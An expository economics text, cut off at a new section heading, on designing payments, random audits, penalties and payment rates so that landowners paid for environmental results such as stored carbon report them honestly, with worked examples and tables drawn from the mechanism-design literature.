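# Mechanism design for honest reporting of measured outcomes, with applications to payments for environmental results

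## Paying for a reported result: the basic problem

Under payment for environmental results, a government agency, a fund or a buyer of credits pays for an outcome, such as a tonne of carbon stored, a hectare of forest still standing or a species recorded on a farm. Someone has to measure the outcome before the payment is made. This is often the recipient, a firm the recipient has hired, or a surveyor working on land the recipient controls, and the recipient earns more when the figure is high. Mechanism design, a part of economics and game theory, studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not and who look after their own interests. It can be used here to calculate which payments, checks and penalties make an honest report the recipient's best choice, and how much the checking costs.

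The principal is the body that pays and sets the rules. The participant (economists usually write "agent") is the person, firm or state that receives the money and can influence the reported result.

### Results or actions

Most programmes pay for an activity, such as a land use or a farming practice, rather than a result, according to *The Devil in the Detail* (Engel, 2015), a review of how to design payments for environmental services. *Should We Pay for Ecosystem Service Outputs, Inputs or Both?* (White and Hanley, 2016) gives the usual reasons for this in the European Union. Officials think a farmer's actions are easier to observe than their results, and the results depend on many things outside the farmer's control. A drought or a fire can wipe out a year's gain. Paying for results moves that risk onto the landholder, who will want a higher payment for carrying it.

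One reason to pay for results is that the principal may be unable to observe effort. Feng and Judd (2026), in *Dynamic PES with MPEC*, model a landholder whose effort is hidden but whose land's condition is visible to both sides. The principal therefore pays according to that condition and lets the landholder decide how hard to work. Paying for results also makes use of landholders' knowledge of their own land. A farmer who is paid for orchids, rather than for mowing on a set date, has a reason to find out what makes orchids grow there. Engel expects satellite data to make results cheaper to monitor over time.

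White and Hanley work out when it costs less to pay for inputs and when it costs less to pay for results. If the regulator knows everything, there is no difference. If it cannot tell which farmers have low costs, it has to overpay those farmers, but it overpays them by less when it contracts on inputs such as land and effort. If one of those inputs is hidden, a contract on a mixture of inputs and results does well, because the regulator can tie payment to variables that are "costly-to-fake".

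Much of the argument for paying for results assumes that the principal sees the result correctly. Feng and Judd state this assumption explicitly because measurement error would greatly complicate their problem. In practice, the principal usually sees a report of the result. An inspector can check a fence from the road, but nobody can see a tonne of soil carbon. When payment depends only on the reported number, an extra tonne on paper earns the participant as much as an extra tonne in the ground and usually costs less to produce.

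### One landowner, one claim

Suppose an agency pays a landowner 10 for every tonne of carbon her woodland stores in a year. This year the true outcome is 40 tonnes, which entitles her to 400. The agency does not know this figure, so it pays her based on what she reports. If she reports 100 tonnes, she receives 1,000. A misreport is a report that differs from the true outcome because the participant gains by it.

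The agency can respond with an audit, a costly check that reveals the true outcome. If the audit exposes a lie, the landowner pays a penalty, which here means everything she loses by being found out: the money she hands back as well as any fine. Suppose the agency audits a claim of 100 tonnes with probability p. Honesty brings her 400. Lying brings her 1,000, less p times the penalty on average. Honesty is at least as good when

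p ≥ (payment for the false report − payment for the true one) ÷ penalty.

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) obtain the same ratio in a general model where the principal announces an audit probability for each possible report. The numerator is the gain from lying, here 600, so the ratio then depends only on the penalty.

If the landowner has to return the 1,000 and pay a fine of another 1,000, she loses 2,000, and the agency needs to audit 30 per cent of such claims. If she only has to return the 1,000, the rate doubles to 60 per cent. If she only has to return the 600 she was not entitled to, the agency must audit every claim, because if she is caught lying, she still keeps the 400 she would have earned by reporting honestly. At any lower rate, she could gain 600 by lying and would risk nothing. The table gives the cost of auditing at 150 per audit, and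 repeats the calculation for audits that detect only four lies in five.

| What a caught claimant loses | Audit rate, every lie detected | Cost per claim | Audit rate, 80% of lies detected | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.30 | 45 | 0.375 | 56.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 90 | 0.75 | 112.50 |
| 600 | 1.00 | 150 | impossible | – |

The right-hand columns come from multiplying the penalty by the chance that an audit finds the lie. A less reliable audit therefore works like a smaller penalty. If audits detect only half of all lies, the audit rate needed with a 2,000 penalty rises to 0.6, and a 1,000 penalty no longer deters the landowner at any audit rate. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) reaches this conclusion for group decisions. In its model, a failed audit returns whatever the person reported, so lying can benefit even someone who knows they will be checked.

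At exactly these audit rates, the landowner is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so the programme cannot count on honest reports. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) adds a margin, so that a lie leaves the reporter worse off by a set amount. With the 2,000 penalty, a margin of 100 raises the audit rate from 0.30 to 0.35 and the cost from 45 to 52.50. When the penalty is only the excess 600, the agency already audits everyone, so it cannot raise the rate to create a margin.

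### The gain and the penalty

The condition offers the principal two ways to audit less: shrink the gain from lying or raise the penalty.

The gain from lying depends on the shape of the payment schedule, and a schedule that is good at encouraging effort can make lying more profitable. In many of their specifications, Feng and Judd found that the best schedule pays nothing until the land reaches a certain quality and then rises roughly in a straight line. Suppose the agency similarly paid nothing for the first 50 tonnes and 20 for each tonne after that. A claim of 100 tonnes would still earn 1,000, but the landowner's true 40 tonnes would now earn nothing. The gain from lying would rise from 600 to 1,000, so with a penalty of 2,000 the agency would have to audit half of such claims.

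Raising the penalty looks cheaper than auditing more often, because audits cost money every year, while nobody lies or pays the penalty if the scheme works. The idea comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), Becker proposed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds that of the alternatives. If offenders are indifferent to risk, a lower chance of conviction with a proportionally heavier punishment deters them just as well and costs less to enforce.

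Some authorities can impose heavy penalties. Das and colleagues cite China's export-control fines, which are five to ten times the illicit turnover. If the penalty were five times the payment, our landowner would lose 5,000 if caught, and an audit rate of 12 per cent would keep her honest at a cost of 18 per claim. Their other example is Virginia, where a driver who evades a toll owes the toll and a fee of up to $100. If our landowner similarly owed the payment plus 100, the audit rate would have to be about 55 per cent.

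Environmental programmes tend to have weak penalties. Limited liability means that the penalty is capped by law, by the participant's wealth, or by what the principal can collect in practice. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, use the term for the strictest version, in which a cheat loses only the reward. Their formula then gives the 0.6 in the example, or 0.3 if the cheat can also lose a further 1,000. Engel found that the usual sanction in payments for environmental services is to withhold future payments, and sometimes the current one. Programmes rarely reclaim past payments, because doing so is politically difficult, and fines also seem to be rare.

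A threat to stop future payments weakens as the contract nears its end. With five years left at 400 a year, the landowner risks 2,000 (ignoring interest), and an audit rate of 0.3 is enough to deter her. With two years left, the rate must be 0.75. In the year before the last payment, she risks 400 to gain 600, and no amount of auditing will deter her unless the agency can also recover what it has just paid. Engel gives this as one reason for longer contracts. An agency can also take security at the start, as the PROFAFOR scheme in Ecuador did when it required guarantees from private landowners.

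### Whether the audits will happen

This reasoning assumes that the landowner believes the agency will carry out the audits. She has some reason to doubt it. If the scheme works, every claim is honest, and the agency spends 150 on each audit to confirm what it already expected. Once the reports are in, an agency short of money would rather skip the audits. Commitment is the principal's ability to bind itself in advance to an audit rule and then carry it out. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* lists commitment as a requirement for truthful reporting, along with fines the regulator can collect and a credible means of verification.

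If the agency cannot commit to auditing, some lying has to persist, because otherwise audits would not be worth their cost. If the agency keeps the 2,000 it collects for each lie it exposes, audits break even only when 7.5 per cent of the claims for 1,000 are false. *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* shows that, in insurance, when the insurer cannot credibly commit to an audit strategy, the claimant's best strategy is to lie some of the time. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, showed that in the best available contract the probability of an audit is higher when the principal cannot commit than when it can.

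### Incentive compatibility and the revelation principle

A scheme is incentive compatible if no participant gains by misreporting. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007), the background paper for that year's economics prize, traces the notion to Leonid Hurwicz in 1972. In Hurwicz's version, telling the truth must be each person's best choice whatever the others do. Later work often uses a weaker version, in which telling the truth is best on average, given how the others behave.

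The revelation principle holds that if a scheme achieves a result when participants respond to it in their own interest, some scheme with truthful reporting can achieve the same result. Theorists therefore seldom consider schemes in which an agency lets everyone exaggerate and then discounts the claims.

Suppose that under some set of rules a landowner does best by claiming 50% more than she has stored, and the agency, knowing this, pays on two-thirds of every claim. The agency could instead ask for the true figure and treat each answer as it used to treat the corresponding inflated claim. Any lie under the new rules would then have the same consequences as a claim she had already rejected under the old ones. So she tells the truth and receives what she received before. A designer looking for the best scheme can therefore consider only those in which landowners do best by telling the truth.

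The argument holds only if every false report is possible and costs nothing to make. Kephart and Conitzer, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, say that mechanism design generally assumes this. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) credits Green and Laffont with being the first to notice, in 1986, that the revelation principle can fail without this assumption.

For example, three landowners might have 20, 40 and 60 hectares of old woodland, and each can overstate the area by at most 20 hectares before the lie becomes obvious. The agency wants to pay the two larger owners but not the smallest, and it has no money for audits. It can do this by paying only for claims of 60 hectares. The owner of 40 hectares exaggerates and is paid, the owner of 60 tells the truth and is paid, and the owner of 20 can claim at most 40. No scheme under which every owner reports truthfully can do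 the same, because it would have to pay for a claim of 40, and the smallest owner could make that claim too.

Kephart and Conitzer (2021), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, extend the warning to lies that are possible but expensive. Environmental evidence is often expensive to fake. Typing a false number into a form costs nothing, but producing soil samples or photographs to support it may cost a lot.

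### Four ways a paid number goes wrong

The landowner's claim of 100 tonnes is a false report, since the woodland stored 40 and her records show 40. The honesty condition fits this case best because an auditor who checks the records or the trees will find the discrepancy.

Tampering means interfering with the instrument, the sample or the site so that the measurement itself is wrong. The participant might mix richer soil into the samples before they go to the laboratory. The laboratory then reports 100 tonnes in good faith, and she claims the same figure. An auditor who compares her claim with the laboratory's certificate will find that they match. The chance that this kind of audit detects the tampering is close to zero, and because the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by that chance, even a heavy fine adds almost nothing. The principal needs a fresh measurement that the participant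 could not tamper with, or must rely on the falsification cost, which is what it costs to produce the false evidence whether or not anyone audits.

The reported number can also be accurate but worthless. Suppose the landowner fells mature trees shortly before the programme begins so that the regrowth counts as new storage. The regrowth is real, so her report is true and an audit will confirm it. Changing the audit rate or the penalty will not deter real activity undertaken only to raise the number. Only a change in the payment rule can fix this, because the problem is what the principal chose to pay for.

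The same fault in a payment rule can lead participants to leave things unmeasured, even if every number they report is true. *Don't look now* (2026), a study of funding for lead-pipe replacement in the United States, concludes that paying for documented need can penalize recipients for discovering it. Such payments do not distort the incentive to measure only when an authority that the recipient cannot influence sets the rate at which the formula credits items not yet measured.

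Honest error is the fourth way. The landowner or the auditor may misread a tape, and if every discrepancy is penalised, some honest people will pay. Suppose audits detect 80 per cent of lies but also wrongly condemn 5 per cent of honest claims, with a penalty of 2,000. Because honest claims now risk a penalty too, the audit rate that deters lying rises from 0.375 to 0.4. An honest landowner then expects to lose 40 of her 400 to mistaken penalties. If looking after the wood costs her 380, she does better to stay out of the programme.

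Even error-free audits can burden honest people. In *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026) study people who claim shares of an estate too small to pay them all. They find that requiring proof can make true claims so expensive that claimants ask for less than they are due. Meir and colleagues go further to protect honest people, requiring that a truthful person never receives less than they are due, partly because some people make mistakes even when the rules reward honesty.

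A common safeguard is to set a tolerance. *Incentive Alignment for Electricity Data Assets in China* (2026), a proposed reward scheme for people and firms that contribute electricity data, treats a report as the true value plus whatever the participant has added, and the later reference measurement as the true value plus its own error. The governing body fixes a tolerance, an audit probability and a penalty before anyone reports, and holds part of the reward in escrow until the reference arrives. Escrow also helps where liability is limited, because the principal does not have to recover money it has not yet released. The tolerance is hard to set because an allowance of 5 tonnes would spare our landowner most accidental penalties but would also let her add nearly 5 tonnes to every claim, worth almost 50 a year, at little risk.

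## Random audits in economic theory: how often each claim must be checked

The honesty condition sets a minimum audit rate for each size of claim. An agency that pays hundreds of landowners can cut the number of audits by more than half by matching the rate to the claim. The economic theory behind this began with deterministic contracts, under which the principal checked every claim of one kind and no others.

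### From certain checks to random ones

In what economists call costly state verification, one side knows an outcome and the other can learn it only by paying for a check. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a firm whose investors cannot see what its project earned. Before the project pays off, the two sides agree which results to verify and how much the firm will pay the investors in each case.

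To keep the firm honest, such a contract must require the same payment for every unchecked result. Otherwise the firm would report whichever of those results cost it least. When a result is checked, the payment plus the cost of the check must be less than that fixed amount, or the firm would pay the fixed amount to avoid the check. The best contract then looks like ordinary debt, with a fixed repayment and an inspection only when the firm does badly and defaults.

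Townsend's model also describes insurance, where the principal pays out. The policyholder bears small losses, and the insurer verifies every claim above the deductible. An environmental programme run this way would pay nothing extra for minor results and inspect every site whose manager asked for more.

Later in the same paper, Townsend showed that random checks can do better than the fixed rule, and called this "a major criticism" of that rule. Suppose a firm's result is either good or bad, the investors check every bad report, and a firm caught lying loses everything. A firm with a good result keeps something if it is honest, so checking every bad report deters lying more than necessary. The investors can check slightly less often and the firm will still tell the truth. The money saved on checks can make one side better off without making the other worse off.

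In *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987), a principal collects money from someone whose wealth it does not know, and it chooses the payments and the audit probabilities together. Both sides care only about average amounts. The efficient schemes use random audits, and people who pass an audit get some of their money back. An earlier version, *A Theory of Auditing and Plunder* (Border and Sobel, 1985), describes the same scheme as a policy for the US tax authority, with rebates for telling the truth.

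The rebate helps because liars cannot collect it. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, point out that a refund given without an audit also attracts liars. In their restatement of the model, the principal therefore gives refunds only after an audit until those refunds reach their ceiling. They also show that non-random audits, which always or never check a given claim, are efficient only if the principal collects as a lender does, taking a fixed sum from everyone who has it and everything from those who have less.

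A programme that pays out can use the same device. Suppose a landowner who falsely claims 1,000 could have earned at most 100 honestly, and that if audited she must repay the money and pay a fine of 1,000. If the agency pays 1,000 whether or not it audits, it must audit 45 per cent of claims for 1,000 to deter the lie. If it pays 900 without an audit and 1,137.50 when an audit confirms the claim, a rate of about 42 per cent is enough, and an honest claimant still receives 1,000 on average. Similarly, under the insurance contracts in *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing* (Fagart and Picard, 1999), the policyholder bears an additional deductible if the insurer has not verified the claim.

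Such rewards need some limit. According to Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Border and Sobel capped them, while Mookherjee and Png (1989) set no cap and relied on people's dislike of risk. A landowner who dislikes risk would rather have a guaranteed 1,000 than a gamble between 900 and 1,137.50, so the agency must pay her more on average to take the gamble. As the rewards grow, this extra pay eventually exceeds what the agency saves on audits.

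### Why larger claims need more checks

In Border and Sobel's model, the probability of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, because a person who owes money gains by underreporting wealth. When the principal is the one paying, the person gains by overstating the claim, so the audit rate has to rise with the size of the claim.

The penalty determines how steeply the required audit rate rises with the size of the claim. If the penalty is always twice the payment and honesty would earn the participant nothing, a claim of any size needs an audit rate of one half, because the gain from lying and the penalty grow in proportion. But if she could honestly collect 100, she gives that up when she lies, which makes a smaller lie easier to deter than a larger one. The 100 is a third of the payment for a false claim of 300 but only a tenth of the payment for a false claim of 1,000.

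Das and colleagues work this out for any number of payment levels. They call the principal's list of audit probabilities, p_k for each report k, an audit vector. A participant who reports level k receives pay(k), and one caught lying about it loses pen(k). The penalty depends on the false claim and not on the truth behind it. A lie at level k is therefore worth the same to everyone who tells it:

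pay(k) − p_k × pen(k).

All liars choose the level at which this figure is highest. Call that highest value u. A participant whose honest payment exceeds u tells the truth, and one whose honest payment is below u lies, so a single threshold separates the two groups. The participants who lie are the ones with the least to lose by it. To hold the value of every lie down to u, the principal sets

p_k = (pay(k) − u) ÷ pen(k).

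Suppose a programme pays 100, 300 or 1,000, and its penalties are twice the payment. If the agency wants everyone to be honest, u can be no higher than 100, the lowest honest payment.

| Payment | Penalty | Share of participants | Audit rate | Audits per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 600 | 30% | 1/3 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| All | | 100% | | 0.19 |

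An agency that applied one rate to everybody would need the highest of the three and would carry out 0.45 audits per participant. At 150 per audit, the uniform rate costs 67.50 per participant and the tailored rates cost 28.50. Most of the saving comes from not auditing the lowest claims, since nobody gains by falsely claiming 100. This reduces audits per participant to 0.225, and the lower rate for claims of 300 reduces them further to 0.19.

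The audit rates do not depend on the share of participants at each level. If an agency misjudges those shares, it will wrongly estimate the cost of its audits, but participants will still have no reason to lie.

The agency could also tolerate some lying. If it set u just below 300, it could almost stop auditing claims of 300 and audit claims of 1,000 at a rate of 0.35. The bottom half of participants would then claim 300. Audits would fall to about 0.07 per participant, but the agency would overpay half its participants by 200 each, an average of 100 per participant. With these numbers, tolerating these lies is cheaper only if an audit costs more than about 830.

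Das and colleagues' algorithm makes this comparison for every possible threshold. For a given group of liars and a given favourite lie, the principal's payoff is linear in u, so the best u lies at one end of its range, next to somebody's honest payment. The algorithm therefore has to test only about m² audit vectors for m payment levels, or about a hundred for ten levels. The result comes as close to the best possible payoff as the user wishes. A second algorithm handles programmes that run for many rounds. It doesn't need to know how participants are spread across the levels, even if the spread changes from round to round. Its average shortfall per round, compared with the best fixed audit vector chosen in hindsight, approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

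### Planning for the worst equilibrium

An equilibrium is a pattern of reports in which no participant would do better by changing only their own report. The same audit rates can support several equilibria, some of them dishonest. Much of the earlier work looked for rates at which honesty is one of the equilibria and assumed that participants would choose it. Das and colleagues judge each set of audit rates by the equilibrium that is worst for the principal.

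One of their examples has two types of participant in equal numbers. Everyone makes a high claim if the principal audits less than one quarter of high claims, and everyone is honest if it audits more. At exactly one quarter, any mixture of the two is an equilibrium. The principal's payoff at that rate is 0.25 if everyone lies, but at a slightly higher rate it is almost 1.875. No rate is optimal, because for any rate above one quarter, a slightly lower one that is still above one quarter would save a little more, so the algorithm only approximates the optimum. The rates of one third and 0.45 in the three-level programme need a small margin for the same reason.

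A fixed audit budget increases the danger. If everyone in that programme reports honestly, the agency needs only 19 audits per hundred participants, so it might budget for that number. If all hundred then claimed 1,000, each would face an audit rate of 0.19, and a false claim would be worth 620 on average. That is more than the honest payment at either of the lower levels, so no participant at those levels would want to be the first to report honestly.

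Das and colleagues calculate the audit budget below which this can happen under any audit policy. It equals the difference between the top two payments divided by the top penalty, which here is 0.35 audits per participant. With slightly more than 35 audits for 100 participants, a participant due 300 does better to be honest even if everyone else claims 1,000. Once the 30 people due 300 claim honestly, the same audits cover only 70 claims, the audit rate rises above one half, and people due 100 also do better to be honest. The agency therefore needs the capacity for 35 audits per hundred participants, although it expects to carry out 19.

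Das and colleagues found that when an agency can buy as many audits as it wants, audit rates fixed in advance can achieve anything that rates set after seeing the reports can, such as a rule to audit everyone if suspiciously many claims are high. Participants respond to the rates they end up facing, and the agency could have announced those rates at the start. The result assumes that penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments from one level to the next, and that each participant is too small to affect the overall pattern of reports. The second assumption is reasonable for ten thousand farms but doubtful for a scheme with five.

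### When the penalty is small

Das and colleagues assume that a caught liar loses at least the whole payment. If the penalty is exactly the payment, the rates in the example rise to two thirds and 0.9, and the number of audits doubles to 0.38 per participant.

Meir and colleagues propose that the principal guarantee everyone a minimum payment and audit only claims above it. A higher minimum leaves a liar with less to gain, so the remaining claims need fewer audits. Suppose the agency in the example guaranteed 300. It would then audit only claims of 1,000, at a rate of 0.7, or 0.14 audits per participant. At 150 per audit, the guarantee would save 36 per participant in audits but add 100 in payments, so it would be worthwhile only if an audit cost more than about 417. Meir and colleagues proved that no scheme does better than a guaranteed minimum on both overpayment and audits if honesty must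 always be a best choice and an honest person must never receive less than they are due.

Even auditing every claim may not ensure honest reporting if the principal can recover only part of the payment. In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, Dai and colleagues (2025) credit Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) and Li (2020) with studying such limits, as when a university can revoke only part of a scholarship.

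In Dai and colleagues' model, a planner gives a resource to one of several competing agents in each round and can pay to audit the winner afterwards. The planner cannot fine anyone or take anything back, so it punishes liars through how it treats them in later rounds. The number of audits it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the theoretical bound for 10,000 rounds is twice the bound for 100. A programme could exploit this if it expects to deal with the same landowners for decades, but not if it pays each of them only once.

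Random checks lose their advantage when the award is all or nothing and the only penalty for lying is losing it. Chen, Hu and Yang (2022), in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*, restate a 2014 model of this kind by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman. With a single applicant, the principal either makes the award without checking or checks every claim above a threshold. An applicant with a poor project gets nothing by admitting it, so any chance of an unchecked award makes lying worthwhile.

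The best scheme again uses random audits when the principal divides an amount among several people but can audit only some of them. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, find that this scheme randomly audits reports above a cutoff. It also adjusts the amounts people receive so that the limited number of audits is enough to keep them honest.

### Paying for audits that find nothing

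In the three-level programme, the audits cost 28.50 per participant and, if the audit rates deter lying, never find a false report. An agency that cannot commit to auditing in advance would therefore prefer to skip them.

Jalota, Tsao and Pavone (2026), in *Combatting Misreporting Fraud in Government Benefits Programs*, study an administrator who makes no promise about audits and audits only when it is worth the cost. In their main model, users misreport just rarely enough that an audit is never worthwhile, so the administrator never audits. The possibility of an audit still limits fraud, and they derive upper limits on misreporting and excess payments from the cost of an audit and the size of the fine.

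In the three-level programme, an agency that cannot commit itself to an audit policy will see most of its fraud in medium-sized claims. If the agency keeps the penalties and an audit costs 150, audits of claims for 1,000 again break even when 7.5 per cent are false. Audits of claims for 300 break even only when 25 per cent are false, because catching a lie there brings in only 600. Ten false claims could therefore join thirty honest ones at the 300 level before an audit was worth its cost, but fewer than two could join the twenty honest claims at the top level.

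Jalota and colleagues nevertheless find that an audit authority can be worth its cost. With two types of user and a suitable budget, the audit budget plus the remaining excess payments never exceeds what fraud would have cost without audits. With more types, the same holds if the fine meets a mild condition. They applied the model to commuter transit benefits for US federal employees in Washington, where employees fraudulently claimed at least $17 million in 2006. In their simulations, a modest audit budget substantially reduced misreporting, with the largest gains where the scope for fraud was greatest.

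Other economists have looked for ways to make the promise of audits credible. In *Delegation as Commitment*, Mookherjee (1989) proposes that a government hand its tax audits to a manager whose pay depends on totals that the public can observe. The government then does as well as it would if it could bind itself perfectly. It does worse if it keeps the audits and commits to the same totals itself. The lesson for an environmental programme is to give the audits to someone who gains nothing when the agency saves money on them.

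Another method is to set the money for audits aside in advance. *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* examines how small this fund can be, since any excess ties up money with better uses. The minimum depends on how the agency draws its sample. If it decides separately whether to audit each of twenty claims for 1,000, with a probability of 0.45, it will carry out nine audits on average but might have to pay for twenty. If it draws exactly nine of the twenty at random, each claimant faces the same 0.45 and the agency never needs money for more than nine. The smaller fund is enough only if the number of claims is roughly what the agency expected. If far more false claims arrive, the agency runs into the budget problem that Das and colleagues describe.

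### Reduced penalties for people who correct their own reports

An agency can avoid some audits by letting participants withdraw a false report for less than the full penalty. Kaplow and Shavell analysed this idea for law enforcement generally, and found only one other author in that field who had, Malik (1993), working independently. Environmental law already contained the idea. The US statute on releases of hazardous substances allows a fine or imprisonment for failing to report a release, on top of any penalty for the release itself.

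In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, the authority examines people with probability p, and those who have done harm pay a sanction s. Anyone who confesses before being examined instead pays p times s for sure. The average sanction for a harmful act is unchanged, so the same people do harm. They now confess, and the authority no longer has to examine them. People who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known sum instead of facing a small chance of a large one.

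In the three-level programme, a false claim for 1,000 carries an expected penalty of 0.45 × 2,000, or 900. A participant who was due 100 has also been overpaid by 900. The agency can therefore let her return the 900 without a fine. She keeps the 100 she would have received for an honest claim, so the offer gives nobody a reason to lie.

When every participant is honest and careful, the offer saves nothing. It helps people who discover a mistake after filing and those who lied despite the audits. If ten of a hundred claims for 1,000 each are false and all ten participants correct them to 100, the agency avoids 4.5 audits on average and saves 675. The saving is larger when audits are unreliable, because the agency then has to audit more often. Processing the corrections also costs money, which Kaplow and Shavell count against the scheme.

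The offer must close before the agency announces whom it will audit. Otherwise, someone due 100 could claim 1,000 and correct the claim only if the agency selected her. She would receive 595 on average, and no one who followed the announcements would ever pay the full penalty.

People who confess may still need to be audited. When people can do several kinds of harm, someone may admit to a minor one to hide a serious one. In this case, Kaplow and Shavell's best scheme audits people most often when they report no harm and never when they admit the worst harm. The agency in the example faces the same problem if a participant due 100 "corrects" a claim of 1,000 to 300, so it should keep auditing corrected claims of 300 at the usual rate of one third.

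### Dividing a fixed fund

So far each participant's payment has depended only on their own report. Many programmes instead divide a fixed sum among participants, so one person's exaggeration reduces what the others receive. How a programme divides the money then affects how much a participant can gain by lying.

Ertemel (2026), in *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards*, asks which rule for dividing a fund needs the fewest audits. Every claimant has a certified basic claim, and some are also entitled to an increment that only an audit can confirm. The fund can cover all the basic claims but not all the possible increments. Among all rules that spend the whole fund when claims exceed it, give nobody more than they claim and treat equal claims equally, constrained equal awards needs the fewest audits. It pays each claimant their full claim or a common ceiling, whichever is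 smaller.

Suppose ten landowners share 1,400. Each has a certified claim of 100, but four claim 300. Under equal awards, the six smaller claimants receive their full 100 and the other four receive 200 each. A landowner who falsely claims 300 therefore gains 100 unless caught. If a caught liar goes back to the basic award of 100 and pays a fine of 200, the fund must audit each high claim with probability one third to make lying unprofitable, an average of 1.33 audits.

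Proportional division pays everyone the same fraction of their claim. The four high claimants would receive about 233 each and the others about 78. If one of the four had claimed only 100, the fraction would have been higher and she would have received 87.50. She therefore gains about 146 by exaggerating, and the fund needs at least 1.69 audits. Proportional division takes money from the certified claims to reward the uncertain ones. Equal awards pays every certified claim in full, which leaves the smallest possible premium for a high report.

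The fund must also decide whether to audit claims independently or together. When an audit exposes one liar, more money is left for the other claimants, including any liars the auditors have missed. In Ertemel's example, two claimants are each due 1. If both lie and the fund audits each independently with probability one half, lying pays 1.25 on average, because sometimes only the other claimant is caught. If the fund instead audits both with probability one half and neither otherwise, lying pays exactly 1 on average, so neither gains by it. In the programme with ten landowners, this means auditing all four high claims one time in three and none otherwise. The average number of audits is unchanged, but the fund must be able to pay for four at once.

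Ertemel's result holds for two sizes of claim and audits that never make mistakes, and other rules may work better in more complicated settings. Equal awards can also weaken the incentive to produce results, because a landowner whose claim is already above the ceiling receives nothing extra for claiming another tonne of carbon, whether or not it was stored.

A landowner above the ceiling also has no reason to pay to prove the rest of her claim. Zumer and colleagues find that neither equal awards nor proportional division can guarantee honest claims if proving a true claim costs anything. A rule they call TAL-1/N, where N is the number of claimants, works over the widest range of costs. For two claimants, it matches the Talmud's rule for dividing a disputed garment, under which each extra unit claimed brings half a unit more. Honesty is then a best choice if proving a true unit costs no more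 than half a unit and supporting a false one costs at least half. With ten landowners, the same guarantee would require that proving a true claim cost no more than a tenth of the amount claimed and that supporting a false one cost at least nine tenths.

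## Payment rules when faking is costly: the falsification model

A principal can also deter lies without audits by relying on the falsification cost. If faking a better result costs the participant more than it adds to the payment, the participant has no reason to fake it.

Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification*, applied this idea to two people who share a risk. The first has an uncertain income and dislikes risk, while the second has a certain income and does not mind risk. Both can see the first person's income, but that person can falsify it at a cost. The best contract that removes any reason to falsify sets a single payment for all low incomes. Above that range, the payment changes by less than one unit for each extra unit of income, so falsifying income by one unit gains the person less than one unit. Lacker and Weinberg also found that the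 best contract overall may involve some falsification, though never at the highest incomes.

In Kartik (2009), *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the receiver does not commit to a rule before hearing the sender's claim. The sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to believe it is higher. Lying has a cost, scaled by a factor k, that rises faster as the lie grows. Kartik lists three possible sources of this cost: penalties after random audits, the work of falsifying the numbers, and a dislike of lying. Almost every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so a sender who told the truth would seem to have a lower number than they do. Near the top of the scale there is little room to exaggerate, so senders with different numbers make the same claims and the receiver cannot tell them apart. As k grows, the claims approach the truth.

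### The best payment rate

A principal that can fix a payment rule in advance has to decide how much faking to put up with. Suppose an agency pays a landowner b for each tonne of carbon she reports. She can store e real tonnes at a cost of c e²/2 and fake m tonnes at a cost of k m²/2. She stores carbon until the next real tonne would cost her b, and fakes until the next false one would:

e = b/c and m = b/k.

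A true tonne is worth v to the agency and a faked one is worth nothing. The agency also sets a fixed sum, positive or negative, that leaves the landowner just willing to take part, as in the standard linear contract described in *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (2025). The agency therefore ends up covering all her costs, including the cost of faking. Its net gain is

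v e − c e²/2 − k m²/2 = v b/c − (b²/2)(1/c + 1/k),

which is highest when

b = v k/(k + c).

The table uses v = 100 and c = 1.

| Difficulty of faking | Rate per tonne | True tonnes | Faked tonnes | Reported tonnes | Spent on faking | Agency's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faking impossible | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| k = 4 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 800 | 4,000 |
| k = 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1,250 | 2,500 |

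The landowner reports 100 tonnes in every row, so the agency can't judge her honesty from the total. At the best rate, the reported total is always v/c, whatever the value of k. When faking is easier, the agency pays a lower rate, and the increase in faked tonnes exactly offsets the fall in true tonnes.

If the agency kept the rate at 80 when k was really 1, the landowner would report 160 tonnes, half of them faked. The higher total would not prove faking, because an honest landowner who could store carbon at half the cost would also report 160 tonnes.

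Paying the full value of a tonne can be worse than paying a lower rate, even though a lower rate reduces the amount of carbon stored. At a rate of 100 with k = 1, the landowner stores 100 tonnes and fakes another 100. The faking costs 5,000, as much as the agency would have gained from the real carbon.

The fixed sum in this example is a fee the landowner pays to join. With k = 4, the agency pays her 8,000 for the reported tonnes, her costs are 4,000, and the fee takes the remaining 4,000. The agency could get the same result by charging no fee and paying nothing for the first 50 tonnes. If it can do neither, the best rate falls by half, to 40, and she stores 40 tonnes and fakes 10.

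Risk lowers the best rate in the same way as the ease of faking does, by adding a term to the denominator. If the landowner's risk aversion is r and chance events give her result a variance of σ², the best rate becomes v ÷ (1 + c/k + rcσ²).

### Why the best rule may allow some faking

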